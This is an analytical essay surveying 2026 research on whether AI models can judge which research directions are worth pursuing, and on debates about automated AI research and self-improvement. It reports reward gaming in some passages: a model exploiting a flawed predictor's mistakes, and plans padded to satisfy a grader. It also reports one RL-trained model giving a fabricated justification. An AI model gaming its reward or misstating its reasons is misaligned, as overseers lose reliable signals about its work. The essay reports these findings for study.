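These models are about a year old, and 38 papers is a small sample. The test also included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it didn't measure whether the models can tell successful papers from those almost nobody cited, which is a large part of research taste. The test had no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models were worse than researchers or the task was close to impossible.

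Citation speed is also a questionable target. A method that is easy to add to existing code may collect citations faster than a deeper result that takes years to put to use. Famous authors and good timing also speed up citations, and neither appears in a summary of the idea. A company choosing its next experiment wants to improve its own models, and it may never publish the result.

### METR's November 2026 update

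Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, and added tasks that depend more on judgment. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and fits a curve showing how often an AI succeeds as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which that curve predicts success half the time. One can write the curve as:

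**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI's time horizon and *k* controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, with *k* = 1, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours would complete two-thirds of 20-hour tasks and one-third of 80-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person.

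*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which would make it ten times as long each year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the new figure is in line with recent progress.

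A particular model's horizon is much less certain than the trend, partly because few people have completed the longest tasks. In January 2026 METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) treated the human times in different ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A five-day horizon could then be about two working days or more than eleven. The trend could also be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

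Equal growth in the horizon doesn't always mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

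These corrections change estimates of how quickly AI is improving at well-specified work. They provide little evidence about taste, because the tasks behind the established time horizons have clear goals and automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two newer METR tests that depend more on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs.

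Accounts of the second test differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgment. These accounts are largely consistent if the best designs have become marginally acceptable but METR still wouldn't use any of them.

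If models can't yet design a useful evaluation, people still have to build the tests that make automated research checkable, as they did in the weak-to-strong study. But their ability rose from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year, so this may soon change.

METR also saw poor judgment when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model completed some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could complete. But on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) found that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

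OpenAI has reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's easier, more verifiable ones. Verifiability may not explain the whole gap, since real tasks can be harder as well as less well defined. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks.

### What would count as the right answer?

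These tests use different proxies for the value of research. Anthropic's judge relies on how a session turned out, TastyBench uses citations, and TASTE uses the opinion of one confident researcher. METR's staff decide whether an evaluation is useful to them. The standard for philosophical arguments is probably expert opinion too, since METR (2026) also tests models on LMCA, a collection of conceptual arguments rated by experts. If models did poorly on all of these tests, the flaws of any single standard could hardly explain it. But the tests cover different models, and the outcome-based test shows the clearest improvement.

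The human baselines are just as varied. Anthropic compared its models with researchers at selected good and bad moments. TASTE's researchers were mostly early in their careers and sometimes judged proposals outside their own area. The choices of a large laboratory's leaders matter more because they control most of the computing power. These leaders might also judge much better, but nobody has measured whether they do. A laboratory's success may owe as much to its chips and engineers as to its leaders' taste, and a leader who made five large bets and won four could easily have been lucky.

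A more direct test would be to carry out both projects in a pair and compare the results. The human proposals behind TASTE were for four-month projects with one or two researchers and a computing budget of $15,000 a month. Carrying out 50 projects of that size, one for each proposal in the benchmark, would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. AI agents could do much of the work faster, but their failures would be hard to interpret. If both projects in a pair succeeded, somebody would still have to judge which was more worth doing.

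## Can judgment about research directions be trained?

Training can make a model better at predicting which papers other researchers will cite, which of two methods will score higher, and which changes will lower a small model's loss. Small models trained this way have matched or beaten much larger ones. The evidence is much weaker for choices whose results take months or years to appear, because there are too few finished projects to learn from.

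### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the reward. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations. A model called Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers and is rewarded for picking the more-cited one.

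An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, but it beat the trained model on computer science papers. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the trained model scored 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%.

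*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) objects that citations reflect author visibility, journal prestige and network effects more than quality. It proposes asking models which direction to pursue next and comparing their choices with what a paper's authors recommended. Tong and colleagues addressed part of the objection with pairs linked to the same researcher and pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge isn't simply recognising famous laboratories or popular topics. But papers whose importance emerges late still get the wrong label, and failed ideas that were never published don't appear in the data.

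Scientific Judge then provided the reward for a second model, which reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. With eight ideas, one that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. The reward ranks the ideas against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them is worth pursuing.

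A panel of three language models compared the second model's ideas with those of its untrained version, though nobody carried out any of the ideas. The panel preferred the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time, and 73.0% of the time when an untrained judge had supplied the reward during training, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the citation data.

### Predicting which idea will work

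Experimental results are a more direct check than citations. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two methods won on more benchmarks, using pairs compared in the same paper. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% before training.

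They also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 difficult pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Luck could easily account for much of that difference. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of those unpublished ideas, so even a modest ability to predict the results would be useful.

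Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used results from public leaderboards to train a model with 8 billion parameters to compare pairs of research ideas. It reached 77.1% accuracy, against 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. On recent leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the pairs were harder for both models and the small model lost its advantage, scoring 45.7% against 46.0% for GPT-5.

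Access to past experiments improves a model's predictions about research more than general ability does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,653 experiments, totaling about 172,000 GPU-hours, from nine research setups and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of new changes. Across five setups, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with results from the same setup. In one setup, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at low effort raised it to 0.89. An AI company's private records may therefore be more useful for this kind of judgment than a better model.

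Models' predictions are still far from perfect. *TasteVal* (2026) asked models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments. They closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that noise allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

### Using predictions as rewards

A good enough predictor could replace most of the experiments that RL would otherwise need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that rewarding a model with real results would take 25,600 training runs. At 45 GPU-hours per run, that would cost over $16 million. Their alternative has four steps:

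1. Researchers run 100 experiments on small language models and record the results.
2. The model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to a training recipe.
3. GPT-6 Sol reads the records and predicts how much each change would lower the loss. The reward is based on this prediction, with penalties for repeated or unworkable proposals.
4. At three points during training, the system actually runs some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and adds the results to the records.

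The model received rewards for about 24,600 proposals, but the whole process used only 200 real runs and cost about $56,000. Lin and colleagues then tested its proposals with real experiments on new tasks. The table shows the results for ordinary language models, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. A negative gain means the change made the small model worse.

| Source of the proposals | Average gain | Best of four | Share that did harm |
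|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| Qwen, imitating 300 past proposals | −12.2 | 5.5 | 72% |
| Qwen, imitating only the successful ones | −23.0 | 9.7 | 67% |
| Qwen, shown 300 past results | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 past results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Qwen, after RL on predicted gains | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

The trained model outperformed the larger model that had supplied its rewards. Its best proposals improved along with its average, unlike those of the model in the Stanford experiment that ended up repeating two simple changes. One likely reason is that the reward included a bonus for less common kinds of proposal.

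The fresh results in step 4 kept the predictions useful. Without them, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. In one case, it predicted that an optimiser change would help when the change actually did harm, and the model being trained came to suggest that change in 79% of its proposals for one family of models. When the system had the real result on record, the share fell to 8%.

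This is good evidence that a company can train judgment about which change to try next. But the judgment is narrow, because Lin and colleagues had already chosen the goal of lowering a small model's loss on a fixed budget.

### Grading research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) uses published papers to set grading standards for questions that no quick experiment can settle. A language model reads a paper and writes down its research goal and ten things a good plan should include. The model being trained sees only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which can see the list, then grades the plan. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items gets 0.7, and loses 1 point if it exceeds 750 words.

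Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and thought them more thorough, but usually found them less feasible. The grader used in training was poor at detecting unnecessary effort, so the plans became more complicated. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did not rise as much. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100.

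The lists can also penalise a good plan for differing from the paper. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that language models read when using software tools. Its list required a trial-and-error method and a rule for stopping when successive versions became similar. A plan that solved the problem differently would lose points. Experts judged 84% of the items necessary, so this may not happen often, but it is most likely with original plans. People also still choose the goals, so the method trains planning more than the choice of direction.

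### Rewarding the final result

The most direct approach is to let an agent choose its own experiments and reward it for how the project turns out. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of the agent's many choices led to the result.

Suppose a project involves 50 decisions, each with a good and a bad option, and every good choice adds one point to the final score. If the agent chooses at random, the other 49 decisions make the score vary by about 3.5 points. Telling from the final scores which option was better in a single decision would take 193 projects with each option, by the formula used earlier for training runs. With ten decisions per project, it would take 36 with each option. The same projects can provide evidence about every decision at once, but only if similar decisions come up again. If a project takes a month, the agent also makes a month of choices before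 it learns anything from the outcome.

Researchers have tried to divide the reward more precisely among an agent's steps. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent summarises its work and cites the steps it considers critical. The training algorithm compares the cited steps in successful and failed attempts, then gives the important ones more weight. But the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that existing methods have been tested on only 5 to 30 turns, and that credit assignment with uncertain rewards is largely unsolved.

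Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, separate the choice of an investigation from the work of carrying it out. One model reads the project's records and writes an order for the next investigation. A separate agent does the work, which may take hundreds of steps, and records the results. Only the choices are trained. The model also learns to forecast how much further the project will improve. In simplified form, the credit for a choice is:

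**credit = improvement + new forecast − old forecast**

For example, a failed experiment that rules out a wrong explanation might raise the forecast from 0.20 to 0.30. The choice then earns a credit of 0.10 even though the score hasn't changed. This gives feedback after each investigation, but that feedback is only as accurate as the forecasts.

Samanta and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four kinds of research, using a proxy for the final score that was easier to compute. The number of problems solved out of 100 rose from 50 to 60 for finding formulas that fit data, and from 8 to 10 for physics. The trained model beat the untrained one in 58 of 100 comparisons on designing neural networks. But the number solved fell from 76 to 48 for working out causal networks. A model trained on the true outcome solved only 56 of these, so the proxy wasn't the only cause of the drop.

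A single model trained on the other three kinds of research did better, solving 84 of the causal problems. It had practised forecasting on causal problems, but not choosing investigations for them. In a language model's comparison of the records, trained models more often ran experiments that distinguished between competing explanations, and less often kept trying minor variations of a failing idea. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked both habits. Samanta and colleagues haven't tested the method on investigations that take hours or days.

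### Does a model need control over its own research?

Another explanation for models' weak research taste is that they have had too little control over what they learn from. On this view, reliable external checks matter less than they seem to, because people develop taste from noisy and partial feedback and learn most from the consequences of their own choices. For example, a student learns which questions are worth asking by choosing a question, designing the experiment and seeing the result, rather than by carrying out a finished plan.

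Language models spend most of their training predicting text that other people wrote, with no influence over what comes next. RL gives them some control, but only after much of the model has taken shape. According to this argument, a model would need to direct its own exploration from an early stage to develop an original point of view. It would still need external rewards, but only to keep its own sense of quality roughly accurate.

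Some of the results above support this. Lin and colleagues' model got worse when it imitated past proposals, even successful ones, and much better when it practised making its own. In Goel and colleagues' work on research plans, imitating reference plans cut a small model's score from 12.0% to 3.4%, while RL with a grader of the same size raised it to 21.7%. Neither is a fair test of imitation, though, because Lin and colleagues had only 300 examples and Goel and colleagues' reference plans were vague. Training other models to imitate thousands of GPT-5's attempts did improve their engineering.

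Judging ideas seems to require less control than proposing them. Mule and colleagues' model scored 77.1% when trained on the correct answers, and about 71% to 73% when trained with RL, where it had to find its own reasoning. Some RL-trained models stopped giving real reasons, and one justified its choices by saying an idea was "more recent" when no dates were given. Wang and colleagues improved a model's predictions just by showing it the results of experiments it hadn't chosen.

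A model with control also still needs checks against real results. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, one real run for roughly every 120 proposals was enough, which fits the claim that external rewards only have to anchor a model's judgment. But when the model practiced without new results, it began to exploit the predictor's mistakes. None of these studies tests the stronger claim that a model needs control from early in training, because in all of them people chose the goal and started with a model already trained on ordinary text.

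### Would learned taste favour a new paradigm?

A judge trained on past research could be very accurate and still reject the next major change in direction. Suppose one pair of ideas in 1,000 includes such a change. A judge that always rejected these changes would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so training would do little to correct the mistake. A test with 1,000 pairs, like the main one for Scientific Judge, would contain about one such pair.

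Predictors tend to struggle when conditions change. In Wang and colleagues' study, a simple method that looks up similar past experiments predicted that a version of the Muon optimiser would help a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Nanochat already used Muon, and the change did harm. Claude Opus 5 predicted the harm almost exactly without any past results, so general knowledge can sometimes correct for misleading experience. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested a model trained to predict the course of training runs. The model did well on pretraining and fine-tuning, but on RL runs it did worse than assuming the last measured value would stay the same. Other methods also did poorly on RL, so RL runs may just be hard to predict.

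Knowledge of a field also goes out of date. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge ended in 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that its weaker reasoning and older knowledge both limited the gain.

A better test would be to take a model that knows only research from before a major change, train its taste on that research, and see how it rates the idea that later succeeded. The tests on papers from 2025 are a mild version of this, but most papers in any year continue existing lines of work.

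Companies could also protect unusual ideas from the judge. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes agents that are told to adopt a distinct research taste and keep it after failed experiments. Its example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for years before deep learning was widely recognised. Such agents would also keep pursuing many bad ideas, so a company would have to limit how much it spent on those ideas.

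A lab could set aside some experiments for ideas the judge rates poorly. This would work best when a new approach scores better on existing measures, as the transformer did even in small models. It would work less well for a change like OpenAI's o1, which didn't aim at a lower loss and so could have looked worthless in an experiment scored only by loss.

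## Does the success of AI in mathematics carry over to AI research?

In his forecast of 13 November 2026, Patel treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. The comparison works well for research that aims to improve results on measures people already trust, but less well when researchers must first work out what to measure.

### Patel's argument

Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. The argument that changed his mind has five premises:

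1. In about three years, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians.
2. It did so mainly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without asking deep new questions.
3. This kind of problem-solving is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies want methods that work and don't need a theory of why.
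4. AI systems will therefore match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
5. Those systems will fit so much progress into a single year that AI will soon equal the best human experts in every field.

The first premise is well supported. One example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with far more pairs. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the proof to a leading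 journal. A few weeks earlier, an amateur had solved another of Erdős's problems using only a GPT-5.4 Pro subscription.

Patel's most striking example is that OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

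On the second premise, Patel accepts that AI has done best in the parts of mathematics with the clearest checks, such as finding counterexamples. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, argues that choosing questions and inventing new fields are higher-level skills than proof, much as proof is a higher-level skill than calculation. He sees very little evidence that AI can do either. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

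That shows how much AI can achieve by solving problems, but people had supplied the problem. Mathematicians had spent generations working out which questions were precise, difficult and important. AI research has some ready-made questions too, such as how to reach a given loss with less computing power, but it has no comparable list of precise problems whose solutions would clearly matter.

### Proofs and experiments

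A proof checker can determine with certainty whether a formal proof is valid, and running it costs almost nothing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but only once per problem. Machine-learning experiments, by contrast, give noisy results and can be expensive.

Suppose an AI tries 10,000 ideas, of which ten work. In mathematics, a proof checker would reject all 9,990 that don't work. In AI research, an experiment might pass 80% of the ideas that work and 1% of those that don't. About 108 ideas would then pass, of which about 100 don't work. Repeating the experiment on those 108 would leave about six ideas that work and one that doesn't.

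Noise that comes from chance alone is therefore manageable, because the second round adds only about 1% to the number of tests. The cost of the first round is harder to avoid. With the noise and prices of the earlier example, testing 10,000 ideas this reliably would cost about $1.5 million, even if the laboratory already knew its baseline's average loss precisely. An AI company could easily afford this for one research problem, but not for each of the thousands of problems that training might require. The surviving ideas would also have been shown to work only in small models.

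Mistakes usually do less damage in experiments than in proofs. One false step can invalidate a whole proof, but if a laboratory adds 50 changes to its training recipe and five are useless, it still benefits from the other 45. Small improvements are also useful on their own, whereas an unfinished proof may be worth little. AI research can therefore make good use of a search whose results are only mostly right.

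### What a solution is for

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, which Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the medallists' account, the solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it. That process may break down if AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can digest them. This is a Goodhart effect, because solved problems were a good sign of understanding only while people needed new understanding to solve them.

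Patel uses the same distinction to support his third premise. Mathematicians care about a puzzle like the unit distance problem mainly because it might lead to new theory. AI companies have the opposite priorities. He adds that deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory.

This is the most persuasive part of his comparison. A company can profit from an optimiser nobody understands, in a way that a mathematician can't profit from an incomprehensible proof. But theory has been useful in AI research too, especially for predicting what will happen outside the conditions of an experiment. The muP method, which lets researchers reuse a small model's settings in a larger one, came from mathematical work on very wide networks. AI companies also have a proxy problem, because a lower loss isn't what they ultimately want either.

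Not all mathematicians agree with the medallists. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and says that machine-checked proofs add to their tools. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but notes that universities and journals have long rewarded producing papers. This dispute is largely about what mathematics is for, so further AI results won't settle it.

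### Is most progress incremental?

Patel's comparison also assumes that large improvements to AI could come from ideas people already have. His example is the transformer, which, according to the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, people could have invented two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, the transformer's central mechanism, could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel.

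Anthropic gives new ideas an even smaller role, arguing that most progress is incremental. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that Claude is good at the scaling up and fixing that researchers do in between. On this view, the pace of research depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly, so research taste may matter little.

The weakness in this argument is that rare ideas can account for most of the progress. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the explained progress on a logarithmic scale. That figure is uncertain, but it makes the number of incremental steps a poor measure of their importance.

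Still, neither change required a wholly new idea. The transformer combined known parts, and researchers found the better balance by carefully comparing many training runs. Both improvements were also measurable in the loss. This is good evidence that systematic experiments can produce major advances, at least when researchers choose the right ones. Douglas's account benefits from hindsight because it follows the ideas that succeeded and leaves out the others that researchers could have combined in 2015. A fairer test would give AI agents only the research available then and count how many experiments they needed to find something as good.

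In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, raised the question of how far the current combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If a much better learner would look very different, a million agents refining the current approach might never find it.

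Anthropic considers a similar scenario, in which research taste, the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, can't come from more compute and data, and further progress needs a new architecture. It thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving. But research taste is among the hardest capabilities to measure, so that trend is only modest evidence that taste will improve too.

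### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but expects some of the gain to be lost in each round. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, he predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He gave three main reasons: automated research is too narrow, adding more agents has diminishing returns, and people will keep controlling the largest budgets.

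Lambert argues that agents do well at improving one metric, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything. Making many ideas work together is harder, partly because benchmark scores are noisy. Suppose a laboratory checks each change on 20 benchmarks and rejects it if any of them gets worse. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of appearing to damage any one benchmark, and the errors are independent, the laboratory will reject 64% of harmless changes. It could instead combine the benchmarks into a single score for an AI to optimise, but someone would first have to decide how much coding ability is worth losing for better writing.

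To explain the diminishing returns, Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

This limits Anthropic's argument that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired taste. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% ten times as fast, research becomes 6.9 times as fast. It can't become more than 20 times as fast, however fast the AI gets. If waiting for experiments takes another 30% of the time and AI can't shorten it, the limit falls to 2.9 times.

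Even a factor of three would be a dramatic change, so Amdahl's law doesn't support Lambert's forecast of linear progress unless improvements also become harder to find. His argument that people will run out of tasks to assign is weaker still. Few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for their agents, but another AI might. Lambert expects AI systems to run out of tasks too, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. The weak-to-strong experiment gives some support to this, because its agents settled on the same few approaches until people gave them different starting directions.

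John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a similar bottleneck in Patel's September discussion. A model can write far more code than a person, but it doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because its judgment is weak and its ability to check its own work is limited. He said that each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. That cycle might continue, but Schulman didn't claim to know how long.

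Lambert has since moved closer to Patel. In March he didn't expect AI to replace top researchers any time soon. By October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) called many parts of training and running models "very verifiable", such as how much text a chip can process per second. He now thinks AI could plausibly automate research on pretraining within two or three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models.

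People still disagree about whether such research would also lead to new kinds of AI. Lambert expects it to make models much cheaper without making them very different. Patel expects it to produce AI that can learn any job. Within a few years it should be clear whether automated research has produced a new training method comparable to the one behind reasoning models, or has only improved existing methods.

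### Who defines the metric?

Patel assumes that AI researchers will have good metrics to optimize. Cindy Wu, in a post on X, objected that "climbing a metric involves defining it". She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into precise ones that a system can pursue without gaming them. Much of that work lies in creating the data and training environments, where mistakes are hard to fix later.

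In his published replies of 24 November, Patel first answered that good metrics already exist. The loss on unseen text is one, and he regards it as the very basis of progress in pretraining. He also suggested metrics that don't depend on any particular way of building AI:

- how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen
- how many open mathematics problems it solves
- how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

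Of these, the video-game test is the most useful. A program can score it, developers keep releasing new games, and it measures learning instead of stored knowledge. In the relativity test, nearly every system would fail for a long time, so the results wouldn't show which of two research ideas was better. Solving open mathematics problems gives a reliable score, but that score can rise much faster than general usefulness. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still can't do his video editor's job.

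Patel's second answer is stronger. He argues that good learning methods are general, so even a narrow metric can reveal them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also works for writing and images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the methods that spread and forget those that helped only with translation. A company would therefore need to test each promising method on tasks that were not used to select it. Researchers could easily study this disagreement by taking a large set of methods that each improved one metric and recording how many also improved others. The agent that AIDE² produced passed a small test of this kind when it did well on four outside benchmarks.

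Wu's point about data is harder to answer. Patel replies that, in his and Jerry Han's study of pretraining, data improved mainly through better ways to filter text and generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can develop such methods without expertise in any other subject, so Patel expects automated researchers to do so too.

However, the study covers public pretraining data, while Wu's objection applies most directly to RL environments, where someone has to define success for every task. Lambert reports that many researchers consider many of the environments companies buy to be poor, although leading laboratories still find them worth the money. He also thinks that many of the faults are clearly fixable. Defining good tasks is therefore a substantial part of the work, as Wu says, but AI may learn to do it. Researchers could test this by training some models in environments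 designed by AI and others in environments designed by people, then comparing how well they do real work.

### What a model can't learn in a data centre

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) grants that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. This is an objection to Patel's fifth premise. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data for them to practise most things.

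Programming is unusual because the internet has a huge amount of code. For most other work, it has descriptions and advice but no record of people doing the work. Reed's example is the card game Dominion, where Claude writes convincing strategy advice but isn't great at playing. He doubts that better learning methods would solve this, because the data is missing and even a very efficient learner would need it.

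He thinks simulation wouldn't solve this problem either, because some of the necessary information exists only once people react to a real product or decision. For example, no simulation can reliably show how customers will respond to a new kind of product if they don't know yet. Companies would have to deploy AI throughout the economy and learn from the results, which takes time. Without this deployment, automated researchers would keep raising benchmark scores and wrongly treat the higher scores as general progress.

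One reply is that automated researchers could invent an AI that learns as quickly as a person. It could then learn each new job in weeks, outside the data centre. Reed answers that nobody could tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems.

This answer seems too strong. A data centre can contain thousands of games, programs and scientific simulations, and researchers can hold some back to test whether a model learns unfamiliar tasks quickly. People also learn many jobs that didn't exist when human intelligence evolved. Reed is more convincing about preferences and events that can only be discovered in the world, but having to discover them might delay a fast learner only briefly. AI companies can also get some of the missing signal from customers' use of their products.

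Patel answers this kind of doubt by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6. He considers both narrow, but GPT-6 does almost everything far better. If automated research makes that much progress in a single year, he expects the next systems to be as general as people. But better research methods weren't the only difference between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI also used much more compute and had years of experience with real users, and automated researchers couldn't speed up either as easily as they could speed up coding.

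In the September discussion, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, raised a possibility close to Reed's. AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but have a limited effect on the world because a gap between those tasks and real ones persists. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some skills that carry over to new tasks.

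Experiments can show how far skills carry over. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online store. How much practice the AI needed would matter as much as whether it won. If it could beat a newly released game after a few hours of play, as a person might, that would count against Reed, but if it first needed extensive practice on each game, that would support him.

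### How strong is the feedback loop?

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would cause one. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, AI research could be completely verifiable and still not lead to runaway progress.

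In a simplified model, let *r* be the size of each improvement as a fraction of the one that made it possible. If *r* is 1 or more, a single improvement keeps progress going indefinitely. If the loop is five times too weak for that, *r* is 0.2, and an improvement worth 10 points leads to another 2, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If it is ten times too weak, the total is 11.1. In both cases, AI adds to the progress that people and new hardware produce but can't replace them.

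Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace. Toby Ord similarly said in a July interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

Today's loop still includes people, which could make it look weaker than it would be without them. By Amdahl's law, going from 95% to 99% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold. Automating the last few tasks could therefore add more speed than automating all the earlier ones, and this jump would be hard to predict from measurements made beforehand. Even without people, a shortage of compute for experiments could keep the loop weak.

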